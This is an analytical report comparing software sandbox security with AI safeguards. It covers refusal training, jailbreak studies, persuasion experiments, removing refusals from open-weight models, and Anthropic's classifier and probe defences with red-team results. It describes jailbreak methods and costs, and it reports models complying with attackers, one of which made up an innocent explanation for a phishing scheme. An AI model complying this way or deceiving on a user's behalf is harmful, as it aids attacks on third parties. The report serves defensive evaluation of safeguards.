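Companies that need more time to test updates can use Extended Stable, a version that changes every eight weeks. When Google introduced it, Mineer said it would get security updates every two weeks but not every security fix. Companies that use it have fewer interruptions, but their staff spend longer exposed to holes whose fixes attackers can already read.

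### Repair times at other companies

Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives a company 90 days to release a fix. If the company meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix is released, which gives users time to install it. For example, if a fix is released on day 47, the team publishes on day 77.

Most companies meet the deadline. Of the 376 flaws Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021, companies had fixed 351 by the time Schoen wrote. Repairs took an average of 67 days for flaws reported in 2019, 54 for 2020 and 52 for 2021. Over the three years, Linux's developers averaged 25 days, Google 44, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. Schoen suspects that Microsoft's monthly update schedule explains much of its delay.

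These figures show an improvement, but it may not be general. The number of repaired flaws fell from 199 for 2019 to 63 for 2021, and the researchers' choice of targets changed. Google's own average repair time fell from 49 days to 22, then rose to 53. Companies may also fix flaws faster for Project Zero, which publishes the details if they are late, than for an unknown researcher.

An earlier count suggests that the share of flaws fixed on time had not changed much. Google (2015) reported that companies had fixed 85% of 154 Project Zero flaws within 90 days, and in Schoen's data the figure is 294 of 346, also 85%. But the rate was already 95% for the newest flaws in the 2015 count, so progress has not been steady.

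### Rescorla's doubt

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked in 2004 whether all this work was making software any safer. Publishing a repair also tells attackers about the flaw, and many owners install the repair late or never. The resulting break-ins have a cost, C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet instead, there is no harm unless a criminal discovers the same flaw, which happens with probability p. The criminal's secret break-ins then cost C_priv, and the public phase follows once somebody notices them. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

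p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

For example, if the secret break-ins do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, p has to be above 1/1.25, or 80%.

The value of p depends on how many flaws there are. If a program has ten left, a criminal has a fair chance of finding the same one a researcher just found. If it has ten thousand, he will almost certainly find a different one, so fixing the one the researcher found hardly affects him. If the pool is small, the number of flaws found each year should also fall as fewer remain.

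Rescorla looked for this decline in a US government database of vulnerabilities. He ran regressions on one version each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, which had 39 to 111 known flaws apiece, and found no significant trend in any of them. He then grouped flaws from a larger set of programs by the year they entered the code. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

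He chose assumptions that favoured a decline where he could, so the fact that he found none is fairly strong evidence against flaws running out quickly. It is weaker evidence against them running out slowly, because samples this small could easily hide a gradual fall. The database was also unreliable about when flaws first appeared, which is needed to measure their age.

### Old flaws in OpenBSD

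*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) worked out when each flaw entered the code by tracing it through the source code's history. The study covered 7.5 years and 15 versions of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. Of the 140 flaws reported in that time, 87 had been in the code from the start.

Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. One of the seven statistical models tested fitted the data acceptably. Under that model, the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. People had found an estimated 68% or so of the old flaws, which would leave roughly 40 still in the code.

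The number of old flaws therefore seems to have been falling, but slowly. Half of the old flaws that people eventually reported survived at least 2.6 years after the first version in the study. The developers also kept adding code, which introduced the other 53 flaws.

Nobody recorded how many people were looking for flaws or how good they were. If researchers lost interest in OpenBSD after a few years, reports would have fallen even if the remaining flaws were just as easy to find. Ozment and Schechter also counted closely related flaws as one, and acknowledged that this could make the decline look faster than it was.

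*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, reached a similar result with more data, covering 263 OpenBSD flaws from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 Firefox flaws from 2011 to 2020. It concluded that both products had become less vulnerable, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Firefox's flaws lasted less time on average, yet it had almost ten times as many for its size as OpenBSD, so quick repair evidently doesn't guarantee that a product has few flaws.

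### How long a secret flaw stays secret

All these studies depend on flaws that somebody made public. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, used rarer data obtained by RAND, the American research organisation they worked for. The data covered more than 200 exploits for flaws without a public fix, dating from 2002 to 2016. More than half were still unknown to the public.

Exploits and the flaws behind them lasted 6.9 years on average after first discovery. About a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. An assessor should not convert the average life into a yearly disclosure rate, or the reverse, because the two results do not fit a single constant yearly risk. With a constant risk, an average life of 6.9 years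 would mean losing about 13% of the flaws in a year.

RAND's 5.7% is much lower than Rescorla's work suggests. Ozment and Schechter report that his fitted models gave half-lives between 10 months and 3.5 years, which would mean people find 18% to 56% of the remaining flaws in a year. If RAND's figure is closer to the truth, fixing one flaw seldom disables the exploit that a particular attacker already has.

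The RAND study warrants caution. Its exploits came from a single group that had supplied exploits to governments, according to Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows*. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the data are few and possibly unusual, and that the study counts only public disclosures. If a foreign spy agency found the same flaw and kept quiet, the flaw would still look secret.

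Logan Brown, whose company Exodus Intelligence sells such exploits, gave a much shorter estimate in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, with an average shelf life of about one year and a maximum of three. His customers and products may differ from those of RAND's source, which could explain the gap. A separate RAND study found that flaws in IT infrastructure lasted about three years on average, longer than flaws in other categories of software. None of these figures supports the idea that a secret flaw usually disappears within a few weeks.

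### The surge of 2026

In early 2026, Google's AI tools found a sandbox escape that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years, even though many skilled people had searched Chrome for flaws in that time. The flaw would have let a hijacked renderer trick the browser into reading files on the user's computer.

Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. That is an average of 536 per version, compared with fewer than 47 before. The numbers stayed high in the autumn. Arghire (2026), in *Chrome 155 Update Patches 247 Vulnerabilities*, reported 247 fixes in October, and Arntz (2026), in *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help*, reported 204 in Chrome 158 in November.

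The surge shows that the earlier, lower counts were a poor guide to how many flaws Chrome had, but not whether Chrome is now running out of them. Suppose a project's developers add 100 flaws a year, and searchers find 5% of those present at the start of each year. The number of flaws then settles at 2,000, because 5% of 2,000 is 100, the same number that developers add. The next rows show what happens if better tools raise the share found each year to half.

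| Year | Flaws at the start | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new tools | 2,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 550 |
| 3 | 650 | 325 |
| 4 | 425 | about 213 |
| Long run | 200 | 100 |

Searchers find 100 flaws a year both before the new tools arrive and in the long run, even though the pool ends up ten times smaller. We can therefore infer little about the size of the pool from a yearly count unless we also know how much searching was done. With only a few months of data, we can't tell whether the surge in Chrome's fixes is the first year of a similar decline or whether each new generation of models will find flaws that the previous one missed.

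Attackers can use similar tools, so the flaws that are now easier for defenders to find are also easier for criminals to find. This raises Rescorla's p and strengthens the case for repair, but it also puts pressure on the people who make the repairs. By March 2026, Google had already received more bug reports that year than in all of 2025. Checking a report used to take a person between 5 minutes and half an hour or more. At half an hour each, a thousand reports would take 500 hours to check before any repairs began.

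Google responded by automating much of this work. Language models now propose fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities, developers review those fixes, and other models write tests. Google also changed its bounty programme to favour reports that add to what its own tools find. Few projects have Google's resources. Chrome alone relies on more than 2,300 outside software components, and Google has helped to fund and set up programmes that support the people who maintain open-source code. The maintainers of a volunteer project like vm2 could receive more reports than they can handle, even if all the reports are accurate.

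Attackers appear to use very few of these flaws before a fix is out. The two record versions and four large updates from September to December contain 1,982 fixes, while the year's count of exploited Chrome flaws stood at eight in November. That is about 0.4%, and a full count of fixes would make the share smaller. The share leaves out attacks on people who had not yet installed a fix. Google still could not have skipped the other fixes, because nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose, and it treats every serious flaw as if somebody will exploit it.

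### Removing a whole class of flaws

Most of Chrome is written in C++, a language that lets programmers manage memory directly and makes certain mistakes easy. In a use-after-free error, for example, a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, and an attacker may be able to put their own data there. All four critical flaws in Chrome's October update were of this type. Developers can fix each flaw, but another programmer can make the same mistake elsewhere in the code.

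A memory-safe language such as Rust rules out most of these errors before the program runs. The compiler rejects code that breaks the language's memory rules, except in sections a programmer has marked as unsafe. The protection therefore covers mistakes that nobody has found or even made yet. In the example of the shrinking pool, a better search removes flaws faster, whereas a safer language reduces the number developers add each year.

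Sixty-one per cent of OpenBSD's code was unchanged after 7.5 years, and people kept finding old flaws in it, so writing only new code in a safe language would take years to have its full effect. Google is first using Rust to replace parts of Chrome with a history of flaws, such as the code that interprets images and fonts.

For the C++ that remains, Google adds protections that make whole groups of errors harder to exploit. One is supposed to neutralise up to 90% of use-after-free flaws in an important part of Chrome's graphics code, with some loss of speed. Another replaces code that can read or write past the end of a block of memory, and 97% of Chrome's own code now passes strict checks for this. These figures are Google's own targets and progress measures, and they don't show whether break-ins have fallen. The team expects such additions to C++ to bring diminishing returns within a few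 years.

Memory safety also doesn't fix other kinds of flaw. For example, a renderer may be able to get the browser to open the wrong file without corrupting any memory. But memory errors were behind about a third of the zero-days in Charrier and colleagues' 2025 count, so removing most of these errors would do more than many years of faster updates, which fix flaws only after somebody finds them.

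### The prediction from sandboxes

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can repair it faster than Google can repair a browser. It can change a safeguard for all users at once without a restart, for example by retraining a classifier after a report, so long repair times would be hard to excuse. This also makes Rescorla's C_pub close to zero for that model, so a repair can be worthwhile even if few attackers would have found the same jailbreak, as long as it doesn't block much honest work.

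If AI safeguards resemble sandboxes, though, testers who put in the same effort should keep finding new jailbreaks at a similar rate, even if the company quickly fixes each one. A lasting improvement should come only when the company makes a change that stops a whole family of jailbreaks, including ones nobody has reported.

Testing this prediction requires a record of how much testers searched, because a drop in the number of jailbreaks found may only mean that they lost interest.

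## Judging refusal training

Refusal training is the AI safeguard most like the Java and vm2 sandboxes, which ran inside the program they guarded. It shares even more with what it guards, because the weights that produce a refusal would also produce the harmful answer. If the comparison is right, people should get past refusal training often and easily.

### How a model learns to refuse

A company first trains the core to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing. The core gets most of its knowledge at this stage, including what it knows about chemistry and software flaws. Further training changes how it answers. In one common method, the company collects pairs of answers to the same harmful request, one that helps and one that refuses, and adjusts the weights to make the refusal more likely. OpenAI's deliberative alignment also teaches a model to reason about its rules before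 it answers.

Neither method is designed to remove the knowledge. Training changes how likely each answer is, but so does the rest of the conversation, so a request that the core almost always refuses in one setting may get an answer in another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests companies' models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the forbidden information it extracted with universal jailbreaks was about as accurate as that from a similar model with no safeguards. Some earlier research had found that jailbreaks made a model's answers worse, but *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

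In 2024, whether a model refused depended heavily on how its answer began. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared Gemma and Llama 2 models before and after safety training. The training had mostly changed the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer and had much less effect on later ones.

Later methods extend refusal training deeper into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with a new one, across three models and on the paper's own scale. This experiment doesn't show how deep refusal goes in the models that companies sell, but the 2024 finding no longer accurately describes what refusal training can do.

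### Plain requests and attacks

Refusal training works well against people who simply ask. Timm and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, tested four companies' flagship systems in July 2026. They sent each system 360 harmful requests about weapons and cyberattacks, ten times each, without a jailbreak. They then tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five subject areas.

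| System | Plain requests answered at least once (of 360) | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 |

These results are for whole systems, so judging refusal training requires separating its effect from that of the other safeguards. Fable's perfect score on plain requests is hardly evidence about its refusal training, because an outer filter blocked every request before the core wrote anything.

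Gemini is more informative because in three of the five areas (cyberattacks, explosives, and radiological and nuclear weapons), no filter stopped the plain requests before the core began to answer. Only one of the 216 requests in those areas got a harmful answer in ten tries. Refusal training probably prevented most of the harmful answers, though a later check on the answers may have helped. Yet nearly half of the expert's jailbreaks were universal against the same system in at least one area. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker who already had their tools would spend about $278 to find a universal jailbreak for Gemini by random search, and $58 for Grok.

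A test by Anthropic isolates refusal training better. When the company introduced its first classifiers in 2025, it compared a model protected by them with one that had only its built-in safety training. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model without classifiers and 4.4% of the time against the model with them. The 86% figure is now old, and it applies to a particular set of jailbreaks rather than to harmful requests in general. A different set of attacks could have given a quite different figure.

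Professional red-teamers rank the two layers the same way. A footnote in the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes jailbreaks of the main model as "much easier to develop" than attacks on classifiers, though it does not give a ratio.

In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Institute researcher Davies (2025) described a model that took his team about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributed the difference to companies' investment in defending a narrow set of subjects. Extra monitoring models often cover only those subjects, so the 10 minutes may be a rough time rating for refusal training with few other safeguards. That rating applies to experts, who had probably jailbroken many similar models before.

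### What attackers typed

In August 2026, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published an analysis of attackers' prompt logs. *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026) reports that the hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, and that most of the models they used were closed, meaning that companies run them on their own servers. Usually the user claimed to have permission or to own the equipment, and the model complied, with no sophisticated tricks that Talos could find.

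A man with little programming knowledge wanted software for flooding websites with traffic until they fail. He said he was testing the defences of his home network. The model had already written the basic tool when it became clear that he controlled many other machines, apparently nearly 2,000 Android televisions, and it objected from then on.

In another case, a model told the operator of a bulk-mail scheme that his plan was close to phishing. When he replied that the addresses came from his own former users, the model dropped its objection and made up an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies' customers.

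Talos concluded that safeguards gave little protection on any platform. That seems fair for these users, but the logs come from people careless enough to leave them exposed. Talos also does not report what share of all requests the models refused, and someone who gave up after the first refusal would leave less to find. The weaker programmers got limited results even when the models complied.

Some of these failures aren't defects in refusal training because, as with the web-server request, the conversation alone doesn't show whether the user is honest. A human consultant would ask for a contract, and the nearest equivalent for an AI company is to verify customers before giving them access to the model. The bulk-mail case is harder to excuse because the conversation contained evidence against the man's story.

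### Ordinary social pressure

A controlled experiment supports the same conclusion as the logs. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked three models how to make regulated drugs and related chemicals. Each request had two versions of similar length and tone, one of which used a familiar principle of persuasion, such as an appeal to authority or shared identity. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance (six), principle (seven) and version, for a total of 126,000.

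Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a persuasion principle, and 19 of those increases were statistically significant. The least effective principles added about 7 percentage points and the most effective added 36, though these figures depended heavily on how the prompts were worded.

Meincke and colleagues deliberately chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes discussed, because persuasion can't have a visible effect on a request that always gets the same answer. The 35.3% is therefore not a normal rate of compliance with dangerous requests. They also used smaller models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) rather than the companies' strongest. The experiment shows that social pressure can change a model's response to a borderline request, but not that flattery can get someone a biological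 weapon.

All three models reasoned before answering, and sometimes identified the persuasion attempt as they did so. This may have helped, since persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1% in a preliminary study of an older model without such reasoning. But that study used an easier request, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Meincke and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from training. Human writing is full of people who defer to experts and do favours for their friends, and later training rewards answers that seem polite and cooperative. If they are right, the habits that make a model pleasant to work with also make it easier to persuade. Chrome's broker process has no such habits, so a compromised renderer can't use this kind of persuasion to get past it.

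### Do more capable models refuse better?

General capability was a weak predictor of resistance to attack in a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks collected in a public competition it ran with the company Gray Swan AI. Differences in GPQA score accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies described the trend as positive but small next to the gains from targeted investment.

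The competition covered several kinds of malicious request to AI agents, and none of the models is newer than October 2025. GPQA is also a narrow measure of capability, as Davies acknowledged. The result therefore can't rule out that much stronger models will refuse more reliably. But given this result, a developer who cites a model's intelligence as a reason to trust its refusals still has to provide the test results.

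### When the attacker holds the weights

Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own computers. An attacker who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so refusal training is then like a lock that the attacker can remove.

The UK AI Security Institute reports that removing trained refusals takes only basic techniques and few resources, that users can switch off any separate monitoring models, and that the developer can't repair a flaw in copies it no longer controls. Nobody is watching those copies either, so no amount of delay is enough, just as a safe rated for 30 minutes gives little protection once a thief has taken it home.

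According to FAR.AI's summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies did not give that figure in the talk, where he spoke only of "much, much less progress", so it is best treated as a rough indication. It probably understates the difference, because a jailbreak of a closed model may soon stop working, whereas a retrained copy of an open-weight model keeps its new behaviour and its owner can pass it on. One attacker in Talos's logs switched to an uncensored model, which did what he wanted without refusing.

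Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive retraining. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. It altered each model with nine methods, trying 40 settings of each, and scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully harmful). An altered model counted only if it kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, some models that looked dangerous had lost much of their ability.

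All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one method. These models were fairly small, but Hossain and colleagues also examined some larger ones, which did not do enough better to be easier to trust. The general finding was that current defences largely fail. The high scores are the clearest evidence that refusal training leaves the ability in the core, because retraining brought out harmful answers without much loss of general skill.

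Developers' own figures have been a poor guide to how well these defences resist retraining. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which papers on such defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps (small adjustments of the model's weights). When other researchers attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, tracks a model's behaviour throughout retraining instead of checking it only before and after, which is closer to how testers rate a safe. Even a good result would not show that a model is secure, because *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves may not need to retrain it at all.

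A different approach is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the core. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered the data used in the first stage of training. Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement that the resulting model had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after attempts at further training. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, calls the evidence early and is unsure how precisely such filtering can work. Filtering changes the core itself, so it is not a wrapper safeguard, and it would be little use for a product like Mythos, whose customers pay for the dangerous ability.

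### How far the in-process comparison holds

The record so far fits the prediction that refusal training would fail often. It also partly supports the idea that a new version of the core can bring new holes. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of the expert's universal jailbreaks fell from 10 to none in biology, but stayed about the same or rose in the other four areas. In biology, a filter also stopped more than 80% of plain requests to Grok 4.5 before the core answered, so the one clear improvement may have come from outside the core.

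The comparison with Java's Security Manager is less convincing for closed models. Exploits could switch the Security Manager off, but a jailbreak leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the next conversation starts with the refusals intact. Only someone who holds the weights can switch off the refusals in the same way.

Refusal can also draw on everything the core understands, while an outside filter is usually a smaller model that may understand less. Java's checks lacked this advantage because they could not identify a program's purpose. In the case of the Android televisions, the model inferred from scattered details that the man's story was false. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations reflect the harmfulness of an answer more clearly as the answer goes on, although the signal was easy to read only at special markers that the researchers inserted.

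But understanding that a request is harmful does not guarantee a refusal. Timm and colleagues asked their four systems to label each of the 360 requests as harmful or safe, and 1,439 of the 1,440 results were "harmful". They counted a blocked question as a "harmful" label, so this is weak evidence about Fable. It is better evidence about Gemini and Grok, which had few filters in several areas and were still vulnerable to many jailbreaks. However, the systems labelled the requests in plain form, and a jailbreak may work by hiding the harm from a model that would otherwise have recognised it.

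If a jailbroken model still detects that a request is harmful but doesn't refuse it, better training might fix much of the problem, and so might a probe that reads the model's activations directly. If the jailbreak hides the harm from the model, the probe could miss it too. The published results don't show which happens more often.

### What to ask a developer for

A developer that wants credit for refusal training should report results with every classifier switched off, using the same attacks and testers as for the full system. Otherwise, a good classifier can hide the fact that the model itself refuses poorly.

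Evaluators should report results for plain requests and attacks separately, with the number of tries for each. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and the tries are independent, someone who asks ten times has about a 10% chance of getting one, and someone who asks a hundred times has about a 63% chance. A test that sends each request only once would make this model look almost perfect.

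The developer should also report the expert time needed in the subjects it defends least. Davies's two figures, 5 hours and 10 minutes, describe the same model, and a company would prefer to quote the 5 hours. For long tasks, the useful measure is how much of the harmful work was complete when the model refused, since a refusal after the tool is finished prevents little. The developer should also report the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, because a model that refused everything would pass all the other tests. It should repeat all of these tests for each new version of the core.

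None of this is enough for a model with open weights. The developer should let outsiders retrain the model and publish how harmful it can become while remaining capable. Unless those results are far better than those Hossain and colleagues obtained, an assessor should assume that anyone determined to misuse the model has a copy that doesn't refuse.

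## Judging input and output classifiers

A classifier has its own weights, so it is more like Chrome's broker process than like refusal training. A prompt that gets the core model to answer still has to get past a separate model. Anthropic's tests suggest that this is very hard, with only one serious success in 198,000 attempts on its 2026 design. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

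Both records can be accurate, because they involve different attackers, systems and definitions of success.

### From written rules to a trained filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first design. The design starts with plain-language rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, and the training examples are based on them. The rules list harmless subjects as well as forbidden ones, because classifiers trained without the harmless ones blocked too much.

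A language model without refusal training then writes requests that cover all the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other software produces more examples by translating and rewording these and adding known jailbreaks to them. Anthropic also mixes in ordinary harmless text to reduce false positives. Because most of the examples are synthetic, it can respond to a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting for somebody to misuse the model.

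Anthropic trained two classifiers, both language models, on this material. The input classifier checked the request. The output classifier checked the answer as the core was generating it, estimating after each token whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate rose above a set threshold, the answer stopped there. The estimate has to come early because users see the answer as it appears, and the company can't take back what they have already read.

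The code around a classifier needs testing too. Outside testers reported what looked like a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Like Wasmtime's compiler bugs, this was a flaw in the code that applied a sound rule.

### A probe in front of a stronger classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together. On its own, the exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the pair, so Anthropic put a probe in front of it.

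The probe uses the activations that the core produces anyway. At each token t, it multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

s_t = w · a_t + b

Here a_t is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. A high score s_t means that the exchange looks harmful. In training, Anthropic averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not get a whole conversation flagged. The labels described complete exchanges, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, so the training gave most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. The probe could then rate the opening of an exchange as harmless and the rest as harmful.

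Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier uses about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

In a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, where the final score was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Only the probe screened the other 94.5%, so the better classifier adds no protection against an attack that the probe doesn't flag.

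The combination seems better than two ordinary classifiers. On about 7,000 exchanges recorded in earlier testing, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the separate classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and still made the same mistakes, so this partial independence is an advantage. But the recorded attacks did not target the combination, and both parts were trained on the same kind of data. Anthropic argues that a core's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its final answer. That is plausible, but it needs evidence from tests in which attackers know about the probe and try to defeat it.

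Other companies have adopted similar designs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new classifiers that monitor the model's activations and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it.

### Results from Anthropic's testers

To test the first design, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty programme, and about 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten questions about weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six.

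The prototype that people attacked for thousands of hours refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of an automated set of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%. Neither system, therefore, had both a tolerable refusal rate and thousands of hours of testing by human attackers.

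Anthropic later acknowledged that a bounty programme for the first generation of classifiers had produced one universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues reported none, so the jailbreak presumably came from a later round.

They also measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from the bounty programme. The core gave harmful answers to 14% of these prompts with refusal training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. About a quarter of the attacks that passed the earlier layers therefore also passed the output classifier. An assessor needs this kind of conditional figure, but the testers had often softened their questions to get past the safeguards. Even a core with no safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts.

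Cunningham and colleagues, who all work for Anthropic, compared four systems. They counted a find as "high-risk" when a single attack got answers to at least six of eight questions, with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk finds | Finds per 1,000 attempts | Compute (first row = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
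| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the drop in added compute. If the classifiers once increased compute use by 23.7%, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

The gain in security is less certain because there were so few finds. If the final system were no better than the one in the row above it, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 finds on average, and one or none almost half the time. Even at the oldest system's failure rate, the chance of one or none would be about 12%. Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, which they were not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

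Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The older figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations and the newer one from individual queries, so they are not quite comparable. Compared with the old design in the table, refusals fell by about a third. The 0.05% rate is still impressive for a system that also withstood 1,736 hours of human attacks. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not hacking, where harmless and harmful requests are harder to tell apart.

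### The Institute's times

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures attack effort by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on biological misuse. The experts jailbroke the older system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. They needed more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak for the newer system, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

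We would expect a better lock to produce this kind of 40-fold increase, but the figure comes from only two systems, in one of the subjects that companies defend most heavily. AISI itself warns that progress can look rapid or very slight depending on which systems and subjects one compares.

The times from 2026 do not show a further increase. In April, AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but The Decoder reported that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

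Claude Fable 5 did not resist jailbreaks for much longer at first. The American think tank CNAS (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. These cases concern hacking, so they don't prove that classifiers for biology have stopped improving. CNAS also attributes the shorter times partly to a new automated attack.

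### Who attacked, with what access, against which bar

| Test | Attackers | Success required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first prototype | About 183 bounty participants | Half the detail on all ten weapons questions | None in an estimated 3,000 hours or more |
| Anthropic's probe and classifier | Human testers | Half the detail on all eight weapons questions | None in 1,736 hours, but one attack answered at least six |
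| AISI, newer of two systems | Expert | A high rate of answers to harmful biology requests | Over 7 hours |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | Experts | Answers to every malicious hacking request supplied | 6 hours |

A footnote in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues gives the best evidence that the attackers' skill matters. For the system with a small classifier followed by a larger one, the bounty participants found no attack that got it to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. Both groups attacked the same design, so the difference probably lay mostly in the people and their tools.

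The hour totals are therefore not comparable. Anthropic's 1,736 hours are the combined time of many people, estimated from logs, and work out to nearly two attempts a minute. AISI's 6 hours are how long specialists took to succeed. Smyth's lockpicker spent a year of evenings on a Bramah lock and failed, but adding his hours to Hobbs's would not make the padlock any stronger. The single high-risk find in Anthropic's test took 30 hours, which is a better figure to compare with AISI's.

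AISI also had unusual access in some of its work. For tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, internal policy guidance, and versions of the model without some guardrails. The testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and have parts of the defence switched off, including some enforcement. This is like giving safe testers the drawings. It helps them find weaknesses quickly, but a real attacker would probably take longer and might lose their account in the process. Anthropic's bounty participants had less help. In the first programme, they got a description of the system and, for most of the programme, one retry after learning which answers had counted.

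Researchers use different thresholds for calling a jailbreak "universal". Anthropic's main result for its newest system is that nobody got it to answer all eight questions. Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal if it worked on 75% of requests in a subject. Six out of eight is exactly 75%, so Anthropic's one high-risk find might count as universal by that rule, if the graders agreed on what makes an answer harmful. A claim that testers found no universal jailbreak means little without the number of questions, the share that must be answered and the detail expected.

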